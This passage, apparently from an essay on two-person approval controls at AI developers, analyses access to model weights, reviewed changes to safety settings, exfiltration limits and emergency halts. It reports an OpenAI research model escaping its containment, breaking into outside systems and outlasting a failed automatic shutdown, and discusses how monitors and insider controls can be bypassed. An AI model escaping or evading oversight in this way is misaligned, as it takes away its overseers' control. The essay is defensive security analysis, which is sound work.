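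IANA can do all this because it needs the root key only a few times a year and plans each use well ahead. It must hold each signing ceremony at least 33 days before the new signatures take effect. An AI developer could not assemble nine people every time a researcher needed to experiment on the weights. RAND found that, at its two highest security levels, its experts disagreed most about the measures that would greatly reduce productivity and collaboration. The ceremony is a better precedent for rare, planned acts, such as moving a full copy of the weights to a new data centre.

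It also shows that the physical counterpart of a second approver is a room that requires two people, not a door with two readers. IANA's multi-factor readers establish who is entering, like the badge and face check at a data centre. The rule that the administrator cannot enter without a witness limits what a correctly identified person may do alone. The two-person room is also stricter than a second approval, because the witness stays to watch, while a colleague at another desk who approves a request for the weights may see only what the engineer chose to write in it.

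## Approving access to model weights

A second approver can stop an engineer from taking the weights only if the engineer cannot reach them without that approval. The second premise of the argument from the door is that, without such a check, a single credential or a single person can be enough to expose the weights. Anthropic's (2026) public history of its safety policy includes an October 2024 plan to use multi-person approval and code review "to remove persistent, high-privilege access to model weights". This plan suggests that some accounts then had such access. Anyone who took over one of those accounts, or bribed its owner, could have opened the weights at any time without anyone else's approval.

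### Four steps to the weights

By May 2025, Anthropic had automated these requests. An employee who needs the weights must go through four steps:

1. She authenticates with a physical security key.
2. She writes a justification.
3. A second party authorizes the request at the time she makes it.
4. She does her work before the permission expires, which happens automatically.

The security key protects against counterfeit login pages. According to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the company's keys work only with particular web domains. If an attacker lures the engineer to a lookalike page at a different address, her key will not give him a response he can use on the real page. Anthropic uses these keys as part of multi-factor authentication, so the system combines dual authentication with dual authorization.

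The approver decides at the time of the request, so they can ask what the engineer is working on that day. A manager who approved a whole project in January would know little about a download in June.

The time limit also reduces the risk. Suppose the engineer needs the weights for four hours a week. If she had standing access, an attacker who took over her account could reach the weights during any of the week's 168 hours. With a four-hour permission, he has to act within those hours or persuade a colleague to approve a new request. Security staff can also treat any use of the weights outside an approved period as suspicious, and Anthropic lists easier monitoring among the benefits.

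Requiring a second person's approval also makes it less likely that a compromise of any one account will expose the weights. An attacker who controls an engineer's laptop can still wait until a colleague approves a genuine request and then use the access. The February 2026 risk report lists two controls that make this harder. Privileged cloud accounts must authenticate again every hour, and sensitive systems reject operations from outside approved network locations. An attacker who steals a login token therefore can't use it from his own computer, though he may still be able to work through the engineer's.

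When Anthropic announced the 2025 safeguards, it described two-party authorization as a practice it had taken from other security-conscious organizations.

### The employees outside the standard

Anthropic's stated benefit is about someone else using the engineer's account. It promised much less about the engineer herself.

Anthropic introduced the system as part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards meant to protect weights against most attackers. The standard covered "basic" insiders but excluded "sophisticated" ones. Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders as people who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them, regardless of skill. An engineer who can request this access therefore counts as sophisticated even if she has no talent for deception.

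So the standard did not cover anyone who could request weights through the approval system. The approver might still refuse a dishonest request, and the rule probably deters some people from making one. But Anthropic had not committed to making its controls, taken together, strong enough to stop a dishonest requester.

Until 14 May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic widened the exclusion in the same month that it activated ASL-3. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives the reasons. One danger that had led to the standard was that a model might help people with basic scientific training make weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic argued that this danger depends on large numbers of people having an unguarded model, and that they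 were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. The few employees capable of stealing the weights therefore did not change the risk much. Theft was mostly irrelevant to the other danger, that AI systems might sabotage the company's research from within.

The argument about weapons has a gap, because an employee who steals the weights can post them online and give large numbers of people an unguarded model. Limiting how many employees have access makes a theft less likely, but it does not limit how many people can use the stolen weights. With invented figures, if 200 people have access and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the company should expect a leak about once in 50 years. That could still be rarer than a good universal jailbreak, which is the comparison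 Anthropic was making, but a developer cannot recall leaked weights, whereas it can block a jailbreak once it finds out about it.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still excluded sophisticated insiders, along with state attackers who have new and unknown methods of attack, but it gave a different reason. In 2025 the company had said that the models it then had did not need protection against them. The 2026 report said that defending against them would need security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

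The August 2026 risk report contains the same exclusion, according to a post on the security blog ai.rud.is (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic adds in the report that no leading AI developer meets the higher bar. It also expects the temptation to steal weights to grow, because stricter customer checks and similar measures are closing off easier ways to access a model's abilities.

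### What Anthropic promises now

In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, which it says include "a number of noteworthy security controls". Anthropic doesn't name two-party control among them, and it reserves the right to change the specifics as long as the measures stay at least as robust.

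This follows from a wider change in the policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions set out the protections required at each level of capability, and committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic came to think fixed lists of controls were too rigid. It now describes its controls in regular risk reports and promises either to keep to those descriptions or to report noteworthy changes.

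Both 2026 risk reports mention two-party control. In February, Anthropic said a second employee must approve requests for model weights "and other sensitive resources". So the rule still exists, but Anthropic could replace it with something it considers equally good without breaking the policy.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well the rule works. In 2025 Anthropic said it was still reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, without saying which controls had them. It removed a detail about two-party control from the public version of the February report. In August it redacted caveats on six of its ten listed controls, and as ai.rud.is points out, readers cannot tell which six. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sensibly justifies such redactions on the grounds that attackers would read the details too. But an approval rule with one undisclosed exception may be much weaker than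 it sounds, because an attacker needs only the exception. The policy provides for outside reviewers who see nearly everything. Such a review is required if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that also approves the choice of reviewers, asks for one. It is also required if a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research.

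For models at that threshold, Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go much further than its own rule. It says developers should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not do much more to cause a catastrophe. That would probably mean restricting everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic says it can't commit to following this recommendation alone. Its own plan relies more on detection. It intends to log all critical development work and have AI systems search the logs for worrying behaviour by people or other AI systems.

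### How many people can ask

How well an approval rule works also depends on how many people can make and approve requests. RAND's 2024 study set benchmarks for this at Security Level 3, the middle of its five levels. Staff would work with the weights through restricted interfaces, which let them run or study a model without handling the files. At most 100, 50 or 20 people would have access, depending on the type of access. Several people, including a key executive, would have to approve each full copy of the weights.

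Much of the later work, including the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, builds on this study. Anthropic's 2026 policy uses RAND's fourth level as a benchmark for the security that the most dangerous models will need.

The caps and the approval rule strengthen each other. Suppose again that each person independently has a 1% chance of being willing to help a thief.

| People with access | Chance that at least one is corrupt | Chance that at least two are corrupt |
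|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |

If one person can take the weights alone, cutting the group from 100 to 20 makes it about three and a half times less likely that the group contains a possible thief. If a theft takes two people, the same cut makes it about 16 times less likely that the group contains a possible pair. A company that already requires two approvers therefore gains more from a small group than a company that requires one. (The figures say only that a corrupt pair exists. Its members would still have to find each other.)

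RAND's experts disagreed about how few people should have access. On the arithmetic alone, a very small group is best, but researchers who study how a model works, or who train it further, need to use its weights every day. If only 20 people have access, the others have to wait for them, and the 20 come under pressure to run whatever their colleagues send. Restricted interfaces may ease the disagreement, because researchers who can measure what they need through a tool have less reason to ask for a copy of the weights. Anthropic's 2024 plan included research tools of this sort, without direct access to weights.

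### A custodian in every pair

Thiergart and colleagues' draft requires dual authorization for sensitive operations, as the NIST control does, but also requires at least one of the two people in any operation on the weights to be a "custodian", someone with the draft's highest clearance.

A team of 20 people who work with the weights contains 190 possible pairs of approvers (20 × 19 ÷ 2). If four of the 20 are custodians and each pair must include at least one of them, the 120 pairs among the other 16 people can no longer approve anything, which leaves 70. Two friends on the research team who had agreed to steal the weights would also have to win over one of the four custodians, whom the company has vetted and watches more closely than anyone else.

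The weakness is that a spy then knows which four people to approach. The draft's remedy is to vet these custodians heavily. Interviewers question them and their references, the company monitors their work intensively, and restrictions continue after they leave. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether this would be enough against a determined state, and suggest governments may have to help.

Split keys are one of the draft's two ways to enforce the rule. They work well for a stored copy that nobody needs for months, but are less suitable for a model in use, because the machines running it need the decrypted weights continuously and can't wait for a custodian each time.

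Contributors to the draft include Anthropic's deputy security chief, OpenAI's security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind. Their involvement suggests that security leaders at several developers take the idea seriously enough to work on it. But according to the draft, a contributor's name does not imply endorsement, so the list is not evidence that OpenAI or Google DeepMind requires a second approver for its own weights.

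### Where the door comparison holds

Approved access to weights is like a visit to a locked room in some ways. The weights sit in a bounded set of systems, the engineer must prove her identity before she gets in, and her permission expires. The likeness is almost literal in the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, which would keep the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single building.

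The comparison with entrance checks becomes less apt when the engineer leaves. A technician who steals a drive from a computer hall leaves an empty slot that someone will notice, but an engineer who copies the weights leaves the original in place and working. When her permission expires, she can no longer open the original file, but she still has the copy.

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. According to ai.rud.is, the key gave them access to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors had used the models through a connection that Anthropic could close, but if they had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have got them back.

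An approval system for weights should distinguish between using them and copying them, which a data-centre entrance check cannot do. RAND's benchmark does this by requiring separate approval for each full copy. Anthropic also blocks the weights from being written to storage outside its security perimeter, so permission to read them does not by itself allow an engineer to copy them out.

### Jobs that never ask

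Most of the time, software opens the weights rather than a person. Each time a group of servers starts running a model, it loads the weights into its processors, and training jobs read and rewrite them continually. Suppose 1,000 groups of servers each reload the weights once a day. If someone spent two minutes approving each reload, the approvals would take more than 33 hours of staff time every day, and staff would soon be approving them without looking.

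Automated jobs therefore need standing access, which two-party control takes away from people. An attacker who can change what a job does can use it to read the weights without any approver seeing a request. The comparison with data-centre entrances is of little help here.

The usual approach is to approve the software that uses the weights, instead of each access it makes. Anthropic's 2024 plan combined approval for people's access with mandatory review of the code that runs in production. Thiergart and colleagues would allow only tested and cryptographically signed programs into a Weight Enclave, and would ban engineers from writing code on the spot and running it there.

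Even this can miss an attack that combines operations that are each authorized, as Thiergart and colleagues point out. One approved program might copy files to a temporary folder before making a backup, and another might send the contents of that folder to a research partner. Neither is suspicious alone, and whoever approved them may have reviewed them months apart. According to the draft, current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent such combinations.

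### Someone else's building

An approval system is hardest to apply when another company owns the building. Anthropic offers its models directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Its approval system governs requests from its own employees, so a cloud company's technician who opens a server cabinet does not file a request with Anthropic.

In 2025 the forum writer Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. Anthropic had committed to withstanding corporate espionage teams, and he took this to include teams at the cloud companies themselves. He thought Anthropic was unlikely to withstand those teams and was therefore probably in breach of its own policy.

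The discussion that followed was largely about who counts as a sophisticated insider, a group the standard excludes. Anthropic's definition refers to people with access to *systems that process* the weights. Read literally, that could include managers at a cloud company's data centre, who can walk up to the machines. Anthropic would then not be in breach if it couldn't stop them, but the exclusion would cover many people who don't work for Anthropic and whose employers may compete with it. If the definition means only people with authorized access to the weights themselves, the standard requires Anthropic to be able to stop those managers.

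Someone replying from Anthropic's side took the narrower meaning but could not explain the policy's broader wording. Their impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against partners' staff who had physical access to the machines but no authorized access to the weights. They added that the judgement was for others at the company to make, and that they did not know every detail of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' security.

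Another reply, in defence of the cloud companies, was that being near a machine does not make someone able to read what is on it. Amazon, for example, designed its Nitro servers so that no employee, however senior, has a mechanism for reading customers' data. NCC Group, a security firm that reviewed the design, found no gaps that would undermine this claim. The other side answered that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long record of defeating its protections, and that a moderately skilled team could probably get the weights from a typical rack while it was using them.

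These positions mostly concern different attacks, so they conflict less than they appear to. The Nitro design is good evidence of protection against a dishonest administrator who types commands at a console, but weaker evidence of protection against a team that takes the machine apart. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues supports Habryka on physical attacks. It reports that makers of commercial AI chips do not design against them, and that the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor in the host computer. Neither source shows that anyone has stolen weights this way, or how many people at a cloud company could get enough time alone with a rack to do it.

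According to its 2025 report, Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including multi-factor authentication, protection against insiders and approval before a model is deployed. A cloud company may well have its own second approver as a result, but if the company's management wanted the weights, the requester and the approver would both report to that management. A rule requiring two people in the computer hall would then help only if one of them reported to someone outside that management.

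Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so the dispute over the old commitment is partly outdated. But that month's risk report kept the phrase about systems that process model weights, so the position of data-centre staff is still unclear. The question is also becoming more important. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report warns that the company is exposed to more possible attacks as it adds computers from providers whose security varies.

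### Limits on what can leave

Approvals control who reaches the weights. A developer can also limit how much data leaves the place where it stores them, whoever sends it. Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind in 2025 and considered them more unusual than its two-party rule.

The limits work because weights are very large and most model outputs are small. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and a thief already has full access to them. The table shows how long the thief would need to send them out at different speeds, and the chance of escaping notice if the security team has a 20% chance (an invented figure) of spotting the transfer on each day it continues.

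| Speed available to the thief | Time to send 2 terabytes | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 gigabytes a second (a fast ordinary link) | 27 minutes | Over 99% |
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days | 60% |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 0.6% |

The developer cannot set the limit at zero, because customers need their answers. If a group of servers produces a million tokens a second, at roughly four bytes each, it has to send out 4 megabytes a second. A limit of 5 megabytes a second would leave a thief one megabyte a second for sending out the weights, which is the bottom row of the table. If the limit were set for a busy afternoon, he would have more spare capacity at night, when customers use less. He could also shrink the file first by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16. The model would lose some quality, but the theft would take a quarter of the time, or about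 six days at one megabyte a second.

Anthropic said in 2025 that its limits on outgoing data did not yet make theft very difficult. It expected to get there over time, and thought it might eventually have to cut the weights off from outside networks. An early benefit of the work was that it forced Anthropic to find out what data was leaving its systems.

The network limits cover several cases that approvals miss. A dishonest engineer whose colleague has approved her request still has to get the file out, as does an attacker who has taken over an automated job and never needed approval. A plausible justification won't get either of them past a network limit. Approvals cover cases that the limits miss, such as an employee who runs the model for her own purposes without moving the weights. The two controls therefore come closer to the independence in the argument's fourth premise than two approvals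 of the same request would, provided that no single administrator can switch both off. Neither control helps much against a cloud technician who removes the hardware.

Thiergart and colleagues would physically limit the connection out of each Weight Enclave, so that the weights could not leave that way even if every other protection failed. Moving the whole file to a new data centre requires an exception to this limit, but such moves are rare enough to justify something like IANA's ceremony. Anything too large for the connection would have to travel on encrypted disks. They admit that this could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, and speculate that couriers could instead carry the updates between sites once a day. A courier whom the guards can stop and search would then take each disk out through a vestibule.

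## Approving changes to safety settings and deployments

An employee can change a safety setting by editing a number or a line of text, and the model then behaves differently for everyone who uses it. She takes nothing out of the building, so neither a limit on outgoing data nor a guard searching people at the vestibule would catch her. According to the second premise of the argument from the door, both changes like this one and access to the weights can go wrong through a single credential or a single person.

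### What the approver has to judge

A colleague who approves a change has to judge its content, while a face scanner only checks identity. Suppose an engineer wants to add a sentence to a chatbot's system prompt telling it to treat official figures with caution. Her colleague can confirm in seconds that the request came from her, but it is much harder to predict how the sentence will change the model's answers across millions of conversations.

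A bad setting also has longer-lasting effects than a mistaken entry to a computer hall. The technician's access ends when he leaves, while the setting affects every conversation until someone corrects it. If it lets through 200 extra harmful answers a day, that adds up to 6,000 in a 30-day month. The approver therefore needs evidence about what the change will do, and the company needs to keep checking that the settings in use are the ones it approved.

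### Two changes to Grok's prompt

Elon Musk's company xAI had two failures of this kind in 2025, both involving the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok. In February, Grok briefly censored sources that said Musk and President Donald Trump were spreading misinformation. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had changed the prompt without approval.

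The second change came on 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. Someone altered the prompt of the Grok account that replies to people on the social network X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began raising theories of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when people asked about something else. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said the change violated its policies and that its existing code review process for prompts "was circumvented". Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported two days later that xAI had reversed the change.

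The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and to set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed. It also promised to add checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review", as quoted by Cheddar.

xAI did not name the employee or specify the new checks, as *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing “white genocide” into conversations*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out. Nor did its statement explain how the employee got round the review, which is what other developers would most need to know. The employee might have edited the live prompt directly, used an emergency route or found a colleague who approved the change without reading it. Each of these would need a different fix.

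The incidents are good evidence that one person acting alone can change how a deployed model behaves. They are weaker evidence about stolen credentials, because xAI blamed its own staff both times. If those employees were using their own accounts, requiring a second credential would not have stopped them. The evidence comes almost entirely from xAI, which had a reason to blame individuals rather than its own procedures. Both changes were also easy to notice, because Grok's strange answers were public. An employee who weakened a misuse classifier would not produce such visible effects, so there may be other, unreported cases.

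Publishing the prompts lets outsiders spot a bad instruction, but they may not be able to predict what an instruction will do. Newsday reported that the newly published text told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority. When someone later asked how many Jews Hitler had killed, Grok questioned the accepted figure of 6 million, saying that numbers can be manipulated for political ends. xAI blamed the unauthorized change for this answer. Outsiders cannot tell whether the authorized instruction to be sceptical also contributed, and a colleague who approved that instruction might not have predicted such an answer.

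Publication would also be a poor remedy for classifiers, because people trying to evade them would read the thresholds too.

### Making the system refuse

In May, xAI had a review process for prompts, but one person could still change the prompt without going through it. Honest employees will follow a written rule, just as they would follow a "badge holders only" sign at a data centre. To stop the others, the company's systems have to block any change that nobody has reviewed, as a lock keeps out anyone without a badge.

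Google has published an unusually full description of such a lock. Most of its software runs on Borg, a system that assigns programs to machines, and a check called Binary Authorization decides what Borg may start. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes what happens when an engineer changes a service:

1. She writes the change, and at least one other engineer reviews and approves it. The owners of the system she is changing must also agree.
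2. A locked-down build system, which she does not control, turns the source code into a program. It issues a signed certificate that records the code it used and a fingerprint of the finished program. If anyone alters the program later, the fingerprint no longer matches.
3. Someone asks Borg to run the program. Borg first compares the certificate with a written policy for that service. If the program does not meet the policy, Borg refuses to start it, even when the person asking has permission to run the service.
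4. If the program passes, Borg gives it the cryptographic credentials it needs to get data from other services.
5. At least once a day, software compares the programs already running with the current policies, and notifies the owners of any that fail.

If an xAI employee had skipped the review under a system like this, the servers would not have loaded the new prompt. The same rules cover the settings that engineers supply when they start a program, so the employee could not have used those to introduce an unreviewed value. The employee also could not have relaxed the policy alone, because Google treats policy changes as code changes, which a colleague must review.

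In its first public description of the check, Google (2019) presented it as a defence against insiders, including outsiders who had stolen an employee's credentials. The check treats a dishonest engineer and a thief using her account alike, because in either case only one account has agreed to the change.

The design also makes two-person approval practical on a large scale. According to Google Cloud, Borg launches more than 4 billion containers (packaged programs) a week, or about 6,600 every second. People could not approve each launch, but they can review a change once and have software confirm at every launch that the program is the one they reviewed. The same check would suit the automated jobs that load model weights.

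A developer that copied the design would have to adapt it. Google requires the full check for services that can reach user data or other sensitive information, and allows weaker policies elsewhere. A classifier's threshold is a single number that contains no user data, so the developer would have to explicitly label safety settings as sensitive. The main check happens when a program starts. If a running program fetches its system prompt from a database every few minutes, an employee could change the prompt by editing the database, without triggering the check. The developer would have to include the prompt in the package that the system checks, or apply a separate two-person rule to the database.

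Google also says that human review before deployment does not suit some work, notably the repeated small changes made when developing machine-learning code, and that it uses other controls there. Much of an AI developer's research is work of this kind. Review is better suited to the settings of a product that millions of people use, because those settings do not need to change as often.

Google's account shows that a very large company can enforce review automatically. It does not show how much harm this prevents, because Google gives no figures for how many bad changes the check has stopped.

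### What AI developers have said about changes

RAND's security benchmarks for AI companies support a similar approach. Alongside its approval rules for the weights, Security Level 3 calls for companies to enforce security policies "through code rather than manual compliance". Level 4 adds "time-buffered review", which probably means that an action has to wait for a set period while others review it.

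RAND wrote these measures to prevent the theft of weights, and its study excluded misuse of models through their normal interfaces, so the measures are not requirements for safety settings. But a waiting period could be very useful for changes to those settings. If xAI had made every prompt change wait 24 hours, the change made at 3:15 a.m. would have been in a queue for a full working day, where any colleague could have seen it. A delay also gives some protection against two colluding insiders, because other people can object before the change takes effect. However, repairs would also have to wait unless the company exempted them.

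In 2025, Anthropic described new controls on code changes. It requires extra reviews for some changes, makes particular teams responsible for critical parts of the code, and requires engineers to sign every change cryptographically. The signature works roughly like a visitor's badge because it shows whose key an engineer used, but only the review involves a second person.

These controls apply to the code repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. Anthropic does not say that they cover system prompts or classifier thresholds, and "some changes" leaves it free to choose which ones get more review. It does say that its build process checks signatures and follows SLSA, an open specification that includes key ideas from Google's check. So there is fair evidence that Anthropic enforces some of its rules by machine, but not that it needs two people to weaken a classifier.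 (Anthropic also uses its Claude models to help review routine changes, which raises separate questions about AI reviewers.)

### A proposal to raise a threshold

An invented example shows what the approver of such a change would need. A misuse classifier scores every request for suspicion from 0 to 1 and blocks those that score 0.80 or more. Students complain that it keeps blocking their chemistry homework, so an engineer proposes raising the threshold to 0.90. The higher threshold would loosen the safeguard, even though it sounds stricter, because a request would have to look more suspicious before the classifier blocked it.

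The table assumes 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| Each day | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| Harmful requests blocked | 900 | 700 |
| Harmful requests answered | 100 | 300 |
| Share of all requests handled correctly | 99.0% | 99.7% |

The engineer could truthfully write that the change improves accuracy from 99.0% to 99.7%, even though it also triples the number of harmful requests the model answers. Harmful requests are so rare that they barely affect the overall figure, and a colleague who saw only that figure would have no reason to object.

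The proposal should therefore give both kinds of error at both thresholds. It should also state which models and customers the change affects, why the engineer wants it and how to undo it. She can count the harmless requests from past traffic. For the harmful ones, she should run a fixed set of test prompts that another team keeps. If she chose the prompts herself, she might pick ones the classifier still catches, perhaps without meaning to.

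The approver needs to see the change itself as well as the engineer's description of it. Approval software can read the old and new values from the files and show them next to the engineer's summary, so that the approver can see any edits the summary leaves out. It should also show how far the threshold has moved since the last full review. Otherwise the engineer could raise it from 0.80 to 0.90 in ten steps of 0.01, each of which would look trivial.

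A cautious approver might ask for a trial on 1% of the traffic, which would let through about 2 extra harmful requests a day instead of 200. The company would quickly learn whether students were happier, because the number of harmless requests blocked in the trial group would fall from about 1,000 a day to 300. It would learn much less about the harm, because the trial group would contain only about ten harmful requests a day and the company would not reliably know which they were.

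The software should not accept approval from the engineer who wrote the change, anyone who helped her write it or anyone she manages. If she works for the product team, which has to deal with the complaints, the approver should come from the team responsible for the classifier's safety. Administrators of the approval software should not approve changes either, because they could alter the record afterwards.

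The log should record the names and times, the exact change, the test results and the approver's reasons. It should also record refusals, because otherwise an engineer could be refused by three colleagues and approved by a fourth, and the log would show only the approval. Each approval should be tied to the file's fingerprint, so that the servers reject the file if the engineer edits it after approval.

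### Reviews before a wider release

Deployment changes can be much bigger than a new threshold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the handling of a model into stages for research, use by staff and release to outsiders. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI tightened its requirements after a research model escaped its isolation in July and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

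During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model. When staff start using the model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before allowing this use, the company tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how the model behaves. For public release, OpenAI adds more tests, including outside testing for the most capable models.

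An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. These bodies weigh evidence about whether a model is ready, which takes longer and usually involves more people than checking an engineer's request. This kind of review does not replace a two-person rule, because one engineer could still have the technical power to release a model that a committee has decided is not ready.

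OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI's aspiration is for this documentation to amount to a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Even a weaker version would help an approver, who could dispute a particular step of the argument instead of having to judge whether the training run as a whole felt safe.

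A stage review covers a model and a specific set of safeguards. If reviewers approve a release with the classifier threshold at 0.80 and an engineer later raises it to 0.90, customers are using a combination that nobody reviewed. The approval software could record which settings the release review relied on and send any proposal to loosen them back to the reviewers.

### Emergencies and old versions

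Sometimes waiting for approval does more damage than the change could. Google lets its engineers override the Borg check in an emergency and run code that nobody has reviewed. The engineer has to give a justification. The system then saves a reference to a copy of the code and alerts the central security team and the team that owns the service. The override also works if the check breaks down, so engineers can still deploy a repair.

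An attacker who controls one engineer's account could use the override too. The alerts would not stop him, but they limit how long he has. In the threshold example, an unapproved move to 0.90 lets through 200 extra harmful requests a day. If the security team reverses the change within ten minutes, one or two extra requests get through. If he makes the change on Friday evening and nobody reads the alert until Monday morning, 60 hours later, 500 get through.

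This makes emergency access more suitable for settings than for weights, which nobody can recall once a thief has copied them.

Many emergencies do not need new code. If a new prompt makes a chatbot misbehave, an engineer can restore the previous one, as xAI did in May. If the company had a two-person rule when it adopted that earlier version, two people have already approved it, so she can reasonably restore it alone. Old versions with a known weakness should come off the list of versions that one person can restore. Anthropic, for example, aims to strengthen its classifiers within days or weeks of learning about a new jailbreak, so restoring last month's classifier could allow a jailbreak that the company had just blocked.

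### One person to stop, two to loosen

A two-person rule makes every action it covers less likely, including those the company wants. This is useful when someone proposes to weaken a safeguard but dangerous when someone needs to shut down a misbehaving system.

Suppose two people are on duty, and each independently recognizes a real emergency 90% of the time and mistakes a harmless event for one 5% of the time. The company can let either of them halt the system, or require both to agree.

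| Rule | Real emergencies halted | False alarms that cause a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Either person can halt | 99% (1 − 0.1²) | 9.75% (1 − 0.95²) |
| Both must agree | 81% (0.9²) | 0.25% (0.05²) |

Whether halting the system should take one person or two depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose there are 20 false alarms for every real emergency. If either person can halt the system, there will be an average of 1.95 needless halts per real emergency and a 1% chance of missing the emergency. If both must agree, those figures are 0.05 and 19%. The one-person rule therefore adds 1.9 needless halts for every 0.18 missed emergencies it prevents, so it is better if missing an emergency does more than about 11 times as much harm as a needless halt. When a needless halt only interrupts a research experiment for an hour, missing an emergency will often be far more harmful than that.

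For proposals to loosen a safeguard, however, accepting a bad one is worse than refusing a good one. If two people refuse a good proposal, customers put up with a strict classifier for another week while the engineer gathers better evidence, whereas a bad proposal accepted by one person does harm at once.

Data-centre doors have a similar asymmetry. People need a badge and a face scan to enter, but in a fire anyone should be able to push the door open from inside.

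OpenAI's *Control Room* (2026) describes a central tool the company has built to track every job in which a model produces output on its research infrastructure. The tool can stop that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 日本時事新聞, the stop happens in the shared system that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build an off switch into her own program. If Control Room itself fails, the models' output stops as well, so an attacker who disabled it would halt the research rather than free the models.

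The 35 seconds begin only when someone has decided to act, and that decision can take far longer. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model found a gap in its restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. That is more than 250 times Control Room's 35 seconds. Requiring a second person to agree before a halt would lengthen the slowest part of the process.

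One person made the manual stop, but OpenAI did 11 days of work before it was willing to lift the restriction. It suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and planned to resume only after confirming that its fixes worked and running more simulated attacks. It also decided not to continue training the model involved.

### When tightening does harm

Making a system stricter can also hurt people. Lowering the classifier's threshold to 0.70 might block another 200,000 harmless requests a day, including some from doctors and from security staff responding to an attack. Halting a product that hospitals rely on could do more harm than the fault that prompted the halt. If one person can halt a product alone, a dishonest employee could also use that power for sabotage.

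Grok's February incident strengthens the objection. An instruction to disregard certain sources narrows what a chatbot will say, so an employee could have called it a tightening. A loosely worded rule that lets one person tighten anything would have allowed her to add it alone.

The best reply is to let one person take any action on a short list that the company has approved in advance. She might be able to halt a model's output, restore an approved version or switch a classifier to a stricter setting that colleagues have already tested. Writing new text for a system prompt would need two people, whether it was meant to tighten or loosen the safeguards. Switching off a monitoring system or a classifier would also need two people, because it removes a safeguard. Anthropic already reserves the right to turn its classifiers back on for an exempted customer if it suspects misuse. That action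 would suit the list because it restores a setting the company already uses for everyone else.

The list could be shorter for products that people depend on. The threshold of 11 from the example also applies here. If halting a hospital's system for an hour would do about as much harm as the emergency, the company should let one person move the system to a stricter setting but require two people to switch it off.

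When one person halts a model, the halt should stay in place until two people confirm or lift it. If they have not decided within, say, four hours, the system should call someone more senior. An automatic time limit would also keep a mistaken halt from dragging on, but it would restart a dangerous model if the people investigating it were slow. At the stricter setting of 0.70, about 33,000 extra harmless requests would be blocked in four hours. That matters, but the company can reduce the number by calling people sooner. The person who ordered the halt should not be able to lift it alone, since someone who wants the model running again may pressure her first.

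## When two approvals depend on the same system

The fourth premise of the argument from the door is that the two checks fail independently. If both people log in through the same service and read requests on the same web page, one break-in could be enough to obtain both approvals. A two-person rule would still force an honest engineer to persuade a colleague, but an attacker may be able to supply the colleague's approval himself.

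### What independence means

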